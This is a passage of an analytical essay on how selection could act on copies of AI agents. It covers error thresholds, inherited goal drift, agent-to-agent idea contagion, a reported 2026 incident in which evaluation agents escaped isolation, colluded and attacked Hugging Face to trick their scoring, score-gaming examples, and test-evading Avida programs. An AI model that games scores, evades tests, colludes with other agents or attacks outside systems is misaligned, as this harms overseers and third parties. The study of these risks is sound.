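A defector would need a rarer kind of change that leaves the model working but makes it start more copies. None of these experiments tested for that, so the share of random changes that would produce a defector is unknown. It probably isn't zero, because attackers have greatly changed models' behavior by flipping a few chosen bits. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* cites one attack that planted a hidden trigger in a neural network with a single flip, and another that used flips to bypass language models' safety training. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an attack that cut an eight-billion-weight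 model's accuracy from 67.3 percent to zero with three flips. The attackers had to search for those bits, however, and a random fault would be very unlikely to hit them. An instance that could search its own weights could look for such bits instead of relying on random faults.

### The error threshold

Copying errors can also destroy the original goal without producing a defector. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much information a replicator can preserve at a given error rate. Let q be the chance of copying one letter correctly, N the number of letters, and σ (sigma) the number of times faster the best version copies than the average of the others. A fraction q^N of the best version's copies are perfect, so it can hold its place only if σ × q^N is greater than 1. The maximum length is therefore

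N_max = ln σ / (−ln q) ≈ ln σ / (1 − q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the best version copies ten times faster than the rest and one letter in 100 goes wrong, the limit is about 230 letters. At 200 letters, 13 percent of its copies are perfect, and ten times 0.13 is 1.3, so it persists. At 300 letters, only 5 percent are perfect and the product is about 0.5. The best version then disappears among its own faulty descendants, even though it still copies ten times faster than they do.

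*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes this from extinction, because the population may survive after losing its best version. The simple formula also treats every error as harmful. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* gives a formula that allows for harmless changes. With that formula, if half of all changes are harmless, the limit in the example doubles to about 460 letters.

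HIV-1 may mutate at close to the highest rate it can survive, according to the simulations in *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold*. Microbes that use DNA are far below their predicted limit of about one mutation per genome copied. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* puts their rate at 0.003 to 0.004.

If every bit in the 16-trillion-bit file mattered, and the intact version copied ten times faster than the rest, the file would need an error rate below one in seven trillion bits. DNA's best rate is about 700 times too high. The bit-flip experiments show that most bits matter much less than this assumes, but digital copying doesn't have to rely on that. A program can split the file into blocks, check each one and resend any that are damaged. If the blocks are a million bits long and one bit in a billion goes wrong, about one block in a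 thousand has to be resent. A longer file takes more time to copy, but its copies are still almost certain to be perfect.

The limit would still apply to replicators that copy their instructions without checks, including self-copying space probes. Such replicators might lose the original goal, but they would also be unlikely to accumulate the many adaptations a sophisticated defector needs, because errors would damage those too.

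### Preserving a goal for millions of years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that error correction could let AI-run institutions keep the same goal for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Written rules are too brief to settle every case, so the institution would store whole AI minds that understand the goal and can judge new cases. Those minds are data, so error-correcting codes can make the chance of losing any part of them arbitrarily small, using only a modest multiple of the original storage.

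The institution would protect computation by splitting each task into steps, running every step on several machines, and passing on the most common answer. Adding machines reduces the error rate exponentially, so a task of w operations takes only about w × log w operations to run reliably. Earthquakes and fires can destroy whole data centres, but the institution can keep copies of the information in many places and replace any that are lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the information.

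The argument is convincing for stored data, but it depends on errors being independent. Forethought considers this a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor hitting a computer and affecting every bit at once. A software bug is a more ordinary example. If three machines run the same faulty program, they will all give the same wrong answer, and a vote among them will not catch it. Error correction would also preserve a defector's files as reliably as the original's. Forethought acknowledges that error correction does not prevent changes that result from correct processing, such as learning.

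### Encrypted instructions and prions

The Foresight Institute's proposal to encrypt a device's instructions would make errors fatal even if nobody checks for them. In an ordinary weights file, changing one bit leaves the others unchanged, so the altered model usually still works. If the file were encrypted, the same change would scramble all the weights, and the AI would produce nonsense rather than keep doing its job while starting a few more helpers than it should. The designer has to choose the encryption method carefully, because with some common methods, changing one bit of the encrypted file changes only one bit of the decrypted file.

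A fault in a device's body would not normally pass to its offspring, because they receive a copy of the original instructions. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky called exceptions such as the faulty robot arm that copies itself "prions", after misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold.

If an instance hands the "start 3 helpers" notes to its helpers, the notes are a software prion. An error in a start-up script that an instance writes for its helpers could spread in the same way. Encrypting the weights would not prevent either. An instance that starts three helpers when others start one has a very large advantage, whereas the faulty arm's advantage was tiny.

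Hardware faults would rarely produce a defector. Meta had six incidents in 54 days, or about one every nine days. At the same rate, a population using a thousand times as much hardware would have about 110 a day, and if one in a million produced a defector, the first would appear after about 25 years. The amount of hardware and the one-in-a-million chance are guesses, and the true number of faults is higher because engineers count only the ones they notice. But instances deliberately rewrite their notes far more often than faulty processors garble them, so rewriting is a more likely source of defectors.

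## What else makes copies differ, and is it inherited?

Instances learn as they work, and error correction does not stop learning from changing them. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote Forethought's argument that goals could last for millions of years, argued that error correction would make mutations very rare in self-copying space probes. Remmelt, an online commenter, objected that this could not work for an AI that keeps learning. Shulman replied that error-correcting codes keep the same program available for eons to evaluate later changes, but that they do not cover every change that learning might bring. He added that learned changes might be stable for other reasons, whether their effects were good or terrible.

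Remmelt objected that a probe able to adapt to new worlds would contain new code that nobody can usefully compare with the original. He also argued that probes free to change their own code might multiply faster than the ones that check it. A stored program could still test new code without an original to compare it with. Whether self-changing probes would multiply faster depends on the size of their advantage, which Remmelt did not estimate.

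Learning would matter much less if an AI stored its goals separately from everything else it knows, for example as a formula that scores outcomes. Forethought raised this possibility but mostly assumed a harder case, in which an AI's values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as they seem to be in humans, and new experience can shift them. Lead author Lukas Finnveden commented that if the goals were cleanly separate, storing them with enough redundancy and error correction would preserve them, and most of his discussion of drift would be irrelevant.

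Current AI agents only partly fit that description. Their instructions are often a separate text, which a computer can preserve perfectly, but an agent's weights and whatever else it has read determine how it acts on those instructions. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents' behaviour changed while their instructions stayed the same.

### Six sources of difference

An instance's context is the text it is working from, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever it has read. A new copy usually starts with an empty context, so it inherits none of this unless its parent passes on the conversation or writes its instructions. Long-term memory, such as the working notes described earlier, outlasts the context, so it is a better channel for inheritance.

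Further training changes the weights. If the system trains some instances on factory work and starts all new factory instances from the resulting weights, the new instances all inherit the change. The effects can go well beyond the task. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which training a model on a narrow harmful task affected its behaviour more broadly.

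Specialisation is a deliberate difference between copies, created through instructions, tools or training. It can affect fitness even when nothing has gone wrong. Instances whose job is to start other instances will leave more successors than instances that do bookkeeping, but this difference lasts only if the instances they start get the same job.

An instance can also modify itself deliberately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that write new tools or take them from online repositories, then store them for reuse on similar tasks. An instance might edit its notes or, with enough access, its weights. An edit to its notes reaches its helpers. An edit to the file from which the system starts every instance reaches all later copies. Such an edit creates no differences among those copies for selection to act on, but it may do far more harm than one defector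 could.

Finally, instances read text that other instances wrote. A message can change what its reader does even though the reader is not a copy of the sender.

In the table, a restart means ending an instance and starting it again from its stored files with an empty context.

| Source | How it arises | Does a new copy inherit it? | Does a restart erase it? | One instance or many? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
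| Context and instructions | An instance reads, converses and receives orders | Only if the parent passes on its context or writes the copy's instructions | Yes for the conversation, no for stored instructions | One, or many if they share instructions |
| Long-term memory | An instance saves notes or records of past work | Yes, if the copy receives or reads the same memory | No | One, or many if they share a memory |
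| Further training | Training changes the weights | Yes, if the copy starts from the new weights | Only if the restart loads the old weights | Every instance that runs on the new weights |
| Specialisation | The system gives groups different jobs, tools or training | Only if the copy gets the same role | Usually not, because the system stores the role | A whole group |
| Deliberate self-modification | An instance edits its notes, tools or weights | Yes, if the edit changes what the copy starts from | Not if the instance saved the edit | One at first, or all later copies if the edit changes the shared original |
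| Text from other instances | An instance reads a message, acts on it and may pass it on | Only if the text is in what the copy receives, though the copy may read it elsewhere | From the context, but not from memory or shared files | One reader at a time, or many through a shared board |

### Goals that drift over long tasks

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how far language models stray from their instructions during a long task. They put each agent in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave it one goal, such as keeping the emissions of the companies in the fund low. The agent then read news stories and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but never directly told it to switch. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80 percent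 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2. The highest possible score is 1.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per setting. With a plainly worded prompt, the agents scored 0.51 to 0.93 when told to maximise profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. A more forceful prompt to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case. With such a prompt, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Drift also correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context, so an agent that had bought the wrong stocks for a while was more likely to keep buying them.

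Models released later in 2025 drifted much less in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 under pressure for 30 simulated quarters and found almost no drift, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. The drift reported in 2025 is therefore partly a weakness of older models. But an agent that resists pressure when it runs from the start may still drift when it takes over from an agent that drifted.

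### Drift passed on through context and memory

Menon and colleagues tested this by letting GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted from its profit goal. They then gave the whole record to a newer model, which managed the fund for ten more quarters under the same instructions. Across ten runs each, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reason at length before acting usually recognised the right goal but often failed to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

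The successors had different weights from GPT-4o mini, so they inherited text rather than weights. In the ten-million case, a hash of the weights would still match while the habit passed from one instance to the next through their working records.

A longer test required the agent to pursue low emissions for 32 quarters and then switch to profit. GPT-4o mini managed those 32 quarters and the next ten before a newer model took over. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within another ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old ones, although their instructions covered the whole budget. Menon and colleagues count this as drift. It might also be a failure to correct a predecessor's investments, which is less worrying than inheriting a different goal.

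An agent's own history can have the same effect. When Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal with the emissions goal after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The effect also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room where agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered from an inherited record, with Qwen3-235B the main exception. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than running a fund.

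Memory can cause an agent to drift even if nobody presses it to change. Some agents store work that received good feedback and later use the most similar cases as a guide. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that this accumulated experience could weaken an agent's safety training or lead it to chase good ratings instead of doing its job properly. In one test, none of the models behaved unsafely without memory. In a customer-service scenario, an agent with memory remained stable until it abruptly became unsafe at round 60. This suggests that a single experience can trigger the change, so inspecting an instance after 50 rounds might not reveal a problem.

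Wu and colleagues built 20 tasks to measure how readily agents from four model services continue another agent's harmful work. On the normal tasks, the agents took prohibited actions in 0 to 5 percent of cases. When the researchers inserted a record of unsafe work already under way, the rate rose to 40 to 95 percent. This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they simply asked for the same harmful result.

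An agent that almost never starts such work can therefore be quite likely to continue it. In a population of copies, the rate at which defectors first arise is then a poor guide to how common their behaviour will become. However, the researchers used a modified model to write the unsafe records and inserted them by hand. They did not show agents passing the behaviour along a chain by themselves, and 20 tasks are too few to measure how often agents start such work unprompted.

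### Text that spreads like an infection

Suppose an instance messages other instances, urging them to check every account twice and pass the message on. An instance that complies picks up the habit without having been copied from the sender. This is more like infection than descent, because germs also pass between unrelated people.

The Price equation separates selection, measured by the covariance term, from changes between parent and successor, measured by the transmission term. Suppose two of ten instances have the double-checking habit and each instance leaves exactly one successor. The covariance is zero because the habit makes no difference to the number of successors. If the message converts two of the successors left by the other eight instances, d is 1 for those two successors' parents and the transmission term is 2/10. The habit rises from 20 percent to 40 percent without any selection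 among instances. It could spread even if its carriers left fewer successors than average, as long as the message converted enough others to make up the loss.

Epidemiologists use R for the average number of others that each case infects. If each carrier of a message contacts k others, and each contact succeeds with probability p, then R = k × p. The message spreads if R is above 1, so each carrier must reach more than 1/p others, or more than 20 if 5 percent of contacts succeed. Few instances send that many private messages about their habits, but one post on a shared board could easily have that many readers.

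A habit can also spread much faster by infection than by descent. If each carrier infects two others and then stops spreading the message, about a million of the ten million instances will have caught the habit after some 20 rounds. Growth then slows because more of the messages reach instances that already have it. A defector lineage with a 10 percent advantage takes about 145 generations to reach a similar share. A round of messages might take minutes, whereas a generation lasts as long as it takes to replace the system's instances.

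Turnover helps a defector lineage but can stop an infection. Suppose a carrier infects one other instance every two hours. If instances run for four hours, each carrier infects two others on average (R is 2) and the message spreads. If the system replaces instances every hour with clean copies, R is 0.5 and the message dies out. This works only if the replacements do not read the old messages or inherit the old notes. If they do, the same text spreads by both infection and descent.

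*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of agents in which three started with a planted goal, and measured R, the average number of other agents that each infected agent went on to infect. R was 1.3 to 2.1 for agents infected early, and fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. The goal reached nearly every agent in groups that ran on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but some agents always stayed uninfected in groups that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

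Individual agents varied widely around these averages. Over 12 runs, 53 percent of the infected agents infected nobody, while the 20 percent who infected the most others caused 69 percent of the transmissions. Some of the 53 percent probably caught the goal late, when few uninfected agents were left. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. In the ten-million case, an instance that writes instructions for thousands of others would matter far more to the spread than a bookkeeper whose notes nobody reads.

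Agents often copied the message inexactly, and tended to keep the goal but reword the instruction to pass it on. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the infection rate was 0.98 for the goal alone and 0.71 for the goal and the original instruction together. A reworded message may spread better or worse than the original, so the messages could meet Lewontin's conditions. Selection could then act on them even if every instance left the same number of successors.

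*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. Six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each, with an idea planted in one agent's instructions. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its final memory file clearly advocated the idea. A belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas generally spread more easily. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up whale conservation and wrote a project to protect whale sounds into their memory files.

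Far fewer agents picked up an idea when the first agent to hold it could reach the others only through one intermediary. In a separate experiment, agents met briefly and lost their context between sessions, but ideas could still persist because the agents had written them into memory and configuration files. Restarting an agent would not remove such an idea unless the operator also deleted it from those files.

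A brief warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete immunity. Stopping an outbreak would not require warning every agent. With an R of 2.1 and random contacts, making about 52 percent of agents immune would bring R down to 1, and with an R of 1.3, about 23 percent would be enough. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat real but currently limited. They used a language model to refine the planted texts over repeated rounds, keeping those that spread well, so we can infer little from their results about how often a contagious idea would arise by accident.

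### The Hugging Face incident

In the July 2026 intrusion that Brennan and colleagues recount, AI agents exchanged text outside an experiment and without permission. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that a flaw in the evaluation made impossible, and they mainly hoped to learn how to trick its scoring system.

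About 95 percent of the agents were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They still behaved differently. They had different tasks and computing budgets, and some became coordinators while others took orders. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another carried on but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

These differences were small compared with how much the agents agreed. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined. At most about 50 of these 533 held back, so most of the roughly 500 agents that never took part had probably stopped running or had not yet arrived. The fact that only 700 of 1,200 agents took part is therefore weak evidence of disagreement.

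The agents may have agreed because they persuaded one another or because nearly identical models with similar problems reached the same conclusion. METR had an AI classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. By its count, 97 said they wanted information about the scoring system or access to it, 25 said they were following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 said they wanted to help their peers. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. They suggest that a shared problem mattered more than orders, though the agents learned of the opportunity from the board.

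Similar behaviour in two instances is not enough to show that one influenced the other, as the convention of personal mailboxes on the board illustrates. An agent set up a mailbox on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. Some eight hours after that, a further mailbox appeared, and within minutes another agent explicitly copied it.

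Agents also passed work to one another through text. The agent that started the main board gave its research notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer then organised hundreds of others. When a technical reset restored an agent's memory to an earlier state, the messages it had already posted remained. After the period METR investigated, another set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that earlier agents had introduced.

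METR noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents violated OpenAI's instructions, but they were not defectors, because they acted together and none is known to have multiplied at the others' expense.

Some of these details may be wrong or incomplete. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. METR also estimates that it had records of only a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

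The incident does not show natural selection, because joining the attack gave an agent no additional successors. OpenAI started the agents, and METR describes none that made copies of itself. The number of attackers grew because existing agents joined in and because OpenAI had launched further batches. Selection could have occurred if, for example, OpenAI had started each new batch from the notes of the highest-scoring agents, and agents that cheated had scored better than the rest.

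## What does selection favour when programs copy themselves?

An AI instance can leave more successors than its neighbours in two ways. It may copy itself whenever it finds a free machine, as the instance with three helpers does. Or a central allocator, such as a scheduler, a training process or a human manager, may score the instances and make more copies of the ones that score well.

When instances copy themselves freely, selection favours anything that makes an instance copy itself sooner or more often, regardless of the effect on the accounts. When an allocator makes all the copies, selection favours anything that raises the score, and a tendency to seek extra helpers brings no advantage. Many real systems would mix the two arrangements, for example by letting instances request helpers and granting more requests to those with good records.

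### Selection for looking useful

Suppose an allocator scores bookkeeping instances by the share of their accounts that balance, and gives each instance successors in proportion to its score. Honest instances balance 90 percent of their accounts and report the rest as unresolved. One variant invents a payment whenever an account won't balance, so it scores 100 percent and gets about 1.11 successors for each one an honest instance gets. If the variant starts as one in ten million instances, it would equal the honest instances in number after about 153 generations. It spreads without any of its members starting a copy of itself, because the allocator creates the successors.

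In the Price equation, selection favours traits that covary with the number of successors. The allocator determines which traits these are, but only through the score. If the score measured the original goal perfectly, selection would eliminate defectors. Where the score and the goal differ, selection favours traits that raise the score, whether or not they serve the goal.

Audits that miss most invented payments do little to reduce the inventing variant's advantage. If auditors find one in five and withhold credit for those accounts, the variant still scores 98 percent, against 90 percent for honest instances. Inventing payments stops being worthwhile only if an instance also loses credit for more than four other accounts each time it is caught. Alternatively, the allocator could give full credit for reporting an unresolved account, and then even occasional audits would put the variant at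 a disadvantage.

Researchers who breed programs by score have found for decades that selection can favour something other than what they intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which collects 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers, suggests that this is probably the most common surprise in the field. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that walk and scored them by their average speed over the ground, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. GenProg, which repairs software by breeding variants of it, was given a faulty sorting program to fix. The test checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that passed by always returning an empty list.

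In another experiment, the scoring code compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the code then gave every program a perfect score. With all scores equal, selection stopped, and a broken program could do as well as a working one.

The experimenters imposed selection in all these cases, and the programs did not copy themselves. Changing the score or banning a trick usually solved the problem. But one team of physicists searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got one with every atom at the same point in space. They corrected their model, got a result that broke a different physical law, and gave up. People retell such stories because they are surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often selection by score goes wrong.

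### Spiegelman's RNA

Another RNA experiment by Spiegelman's group shows what happens when the only requirement is speed. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman started with RNA from the virus Qβ and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved about a twelfth of the mixture to a fresh tube and let copying start again. Any type of RNA that multiplied less than about twelvefold between transfers therefore became scarcer. They made 74 transfers, shortening the interval in steps from 20 minutes to five.

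The RNA lost its ability to produce viruses after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, it had lost 83 percent of its length. The enzyme was making new RNA 2.6 times as fast, and because each molecule was shorter, the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, a review, notes that the final RNA had lost all three of the virus's genes but kept the sequence by which the enzyme recognises it.

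In a living cell, a virus without those genes could not make its coat or its part of the copying enzyme. In the tube, the virus needed no coat and the researchers supplied the enzyme, so the genes only slowed its copying. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the molecules were not strictly replicating themselves, because they relied on the supplied enzyme.

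Mills and colleagues partly imposed the selection by choosing the timing, but they never examined the molecules and picked winners, as an allocator would. An AI operator could create similar conditions by accident. Suppose a computer starts a new helper as soon as an instance reports that it is ready, and loading the accounting rules takes most of an instance's start-up time. An instance that skips the rules is ready sooner and gets its helper sooner. If the helper inherits the shortcut, the rules will gradually disappear from the population, even if nothing rewards bad bookkeeping.

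### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copied themselves and no score determined which survived. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he started with one program of 80 instructions, which did nothing but copy itself, in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Programs took turns using the processor. The system flipped a bit at random about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and more rarely elsewhere in memory. When the memory was about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper began to delete programs, mainly old ones and ones that made errors. A program could read and run another program's instructions but couldn't overwrite them.

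Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray traced one to a single flipped bit. In the original program, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying code and 1110 marks the end of the program. If a bit flips and turns the first pattern into the second, the program measures its length only up to the start of its copying code, and so copies 45 instructions instead of 80. The offspring has no copying code, so when it tries to copy itself it searches nearby memory and runs a neighbour's.

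This parasite can't reproduce alone, but it has only 45 instructions to copy. When Ray gave every program the same amount of processor time, the parasite could outcompete its hosts, but it could not eliminate them. Once hosts became scarce, the parasites' searches failed. These errors moved the parasites up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered.

Programs of 79 instructions then appeared that resisted the first parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite got past their resistance. Other programs, 80 instructions long, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran such a program's copying code, the code kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the host's, so the parasite spent the rest of its processor time copying the host. These programs drove the parasites to extinction.

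The surviving population had rid itself of one kind of cheater. Its members were closely related, and some of their descendants shrank to 61 instructions by relying on similar neighbours to pass control back to them. This reliance made them vulnerable to another kind of cheater, programs of 27 instructions that settled between the neighbours and captured control as it passed.

The parasites evolved without being scored, but Ray's rules still influenced which programs did well. Small parasites flourished when the rules favoured short programs. When he gave longer programs proportionally more time, programs stayed about 80 instructions long for 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions of running time, then jumped to between 400 and 800. In one run whose rules favoured large programs, they grew beyond 23,000 instructions. An AI's operator would face the same choice, since giving every instance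 an equal share of computing favours different instances than allocating it by job does.

Ray also designed Tierra's programming language to tolerate mutations, because a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it. Tierra is therefore a poor guide to random faults in an AI's software. It may be a better guide to changes in working notes and messages, which agents can reword without making them useless. For example, an instance that had lost permission to start helpers could still spread if its notes led other instances to start helpers that inherit those notes.

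Tierra began with a program that Ray wrote by hand, but self-copying programs can also arise without a designed ancestor. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google filled a memory with short random programs, repeatedly joined two of them, ran the result as one program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves again. Nothing scored or selected the programs, yet ones that copied themselves onto others tended to appear and take over, even without random mutation. The result depended on the programming language, since the team never saw a self-copier in one very simple language, although one was possible. It also depended on letting programs overwrite each other, which Tierra forbade and an AI's operator could also forbid.

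### Why parasites keep coming back

There is a general argument for expecting parasites like Tierra's that doesn't depend on Ray's design. In *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017) use simple thought experiments to argue that parasite-free populations of replicators are evolutionarily unstable, so parasites are bound to arise in simple replicator systems and to persist as life evolves.

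A follow-up, *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* (Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues, 2018), shows the assumptions such an argument needs. It starts with what seems to be the simplest possible case. The hosts carry instructions for making a copying enzyme, and everything mixes freely, so any enzyme can meet any genome. A minimal mutation then produces a genome that no longer makes the enzyme but can still be copied by it.

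The population can't stay free of parasites because they reproduce faster than hosts. If making the enzyme reduces a host's reproduction by a tenth, a parasite that gets copied without making it leaves about 1.11 successors for each one a host leaves. As parasites spread, less enzyme is available, but the shortage slows hosts and parasites equally, so parasites keep their advantage. If mixing is incomplete, as in Tierra, where a parasite could use only nearby code, a local shortage of hosts slows parasites more than hosts, and the two can coexist.

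A defence may not last either. Hosts may eliminate the parasites by checking each genome before copying it. If checking lowers their reproduction by 1 percent, a host that stops checking once the parasites are gone will reproduce about 1 percent more than the others. Its descendants will gradually take over, and the population will become vulnerable again.

The argument is strong where its assumptions hold, but an AI's operator can break several of them. If a machine outside the population copies only files that match a stored hash, mutant files no longer get copied, and no instance can save effort by dropping the check because the outside machine runs it. The argument also doesn't establish how long a parasite would take to appear. If a parasite needs a mutation with a chance of 10⁻³⁰ per copying, its inevitability would make no practical difference. The assumptions are much closer to the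 truth for instances that inherit one another's notes and can start one another's helpers.

### Programs that stopped copying during a test

Avida is a later system in which self-copying programs can speed up their own copying by performing small computing tasks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts how Charles Ofria, one of its developers, tried to prevent these speedups so he could study how programs cope with high mutation rates. After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

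Copying rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved that did not copy themselves when they received those inputs. These programs passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. They didn't need to understand that they were in a test, because the test eliminated faster mutants that reacted normally and spared any that happened to react this way.

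Ofria next made the test inputs as random as the ordinary ones. This helped, but programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped them up only some of the time. A program that performed a task half of the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, its descendants could use the task to copy themselves faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage during normal running and deleting any program as soon as it would have outpaced its ancestors.

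The programs copied themselves freely, but Ofria imposed the deletions, which favoured programs that evaded his test. The test was also weak because each lineage had to pass it only once. If half of all fast mutants pass such a test, it halves the number of new lineages but does not slow the ones that get through. Repeating the test in every generation would have slowed them too, as regular inspections do.

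### Generations of language-model agents

The best-known early experiment on selection among language-model agents is *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024). Agents took turns deciding how much of their resources to give to a partner, who received twice what the donor gave up. Donors could see how others had recently behaved. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents scored much higher on average than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and GPT-4o groups scored lowest. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

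The experimenters imposed the selection, and the agents inherited text rather than weights. Selecting the richest agents does not always favour meanness, because a generous agent can prosper if others reward its reputation. All three models are now old, so the ranking is only of historical interest.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes a simulation in which an evaluator copies AI models according to their scores on a safety test. The simulated models are sets of "beliefs", not actual language models. Each belief has two numbers, one for how good it looks on the test and one for how much good it does. A belief that looks good but does harm counts as deceptive. The evaluator acts as a central allocator, making models with higher test scores more likely to be parents of the next generation.

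In the simplest version, the outcome depended mainly on how closely appearance matched reality. When the two were unrelated, deceptive beliefs rose from a quarter of all beliefs to about 35 percent, because the test removed beliefs that looked bad and left the deceptive ones. When the two matched perfectly, there were no deceptive beliefs. The strength of selection made little difference to their final share.

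Eicher found a more alarming increase in a version with separate groups of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs. When the deceptive group supplied 10 percent of the beliefs at the start, 32 percent of beliefs were deceptive at the end. The true increase is probably smaller, because the 10 percent includes only beliefs from the deceptive group, while the 32 percent includes every belief that looks good and does harm, and some of those can come from the neutral group.

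When copies could pick up new beliefs at random, the average test score under strong selection rose to 0.96, compared with 0.70 without such mutations. As Eicher increased the strength of selection, the models' real value fell slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083, but an evaluator who looked only at the scores would have seen steady progress.

Eicher also tested remedies. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered real value when used alone. Gradually improving the evaluator's ability to tell good beliefs from bad ones reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Combining both with mutation reduced the share by 8.7 points and raised real value without significantly changing test scores. Eicher treats a lower score as a serious drawback, but a score inflated by deceptive beliefs ought to fall when the evaluator improves. The simulation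 makes the danger of selecting on a flawed score precise, but its numbers are weak evidence about real models, whose beliefs are not independent pairs of numbers.

### EleutherAI's model of uncooperative AI work

Defectors can become common even without an advantage in copying themselves, if ordinary instances keep producing them. In 2026, the research group EleutherAI built a mathematical model of the work AI does to develop future AI. The model divides this work into cooperative and uncooperative kinds. Each kind partly reproduces itself by influencing the next generation of systems, and uncooperative work also makes those systems harder to oversee. The model covers the whole AI industry rather than the copies of one AI, and it includes neither a central score nor free self-copying.

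The central assumption is that both kinds of work reproduce themselves equally well when given equal resources. Hendrycks had argued that uncooperative AIs would probably spread better. EleutherAI treats the question as open, but starts from equality because new training methods inherit much from old ones regardless of their effects, and because each side may be able to copy any strategy that works for the other.

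Uncooperative work nevertheless grows from 5 percent of the total to about 25 percent in the central estimate, because cooperative developers, human or AI, accidentally turn about 6.2 percent of their effort into uncooperative work. No uncooperative effort accidentally becomes cooperative. Developers detect and correct some of the uncooperative work, about 28 percent at the start.

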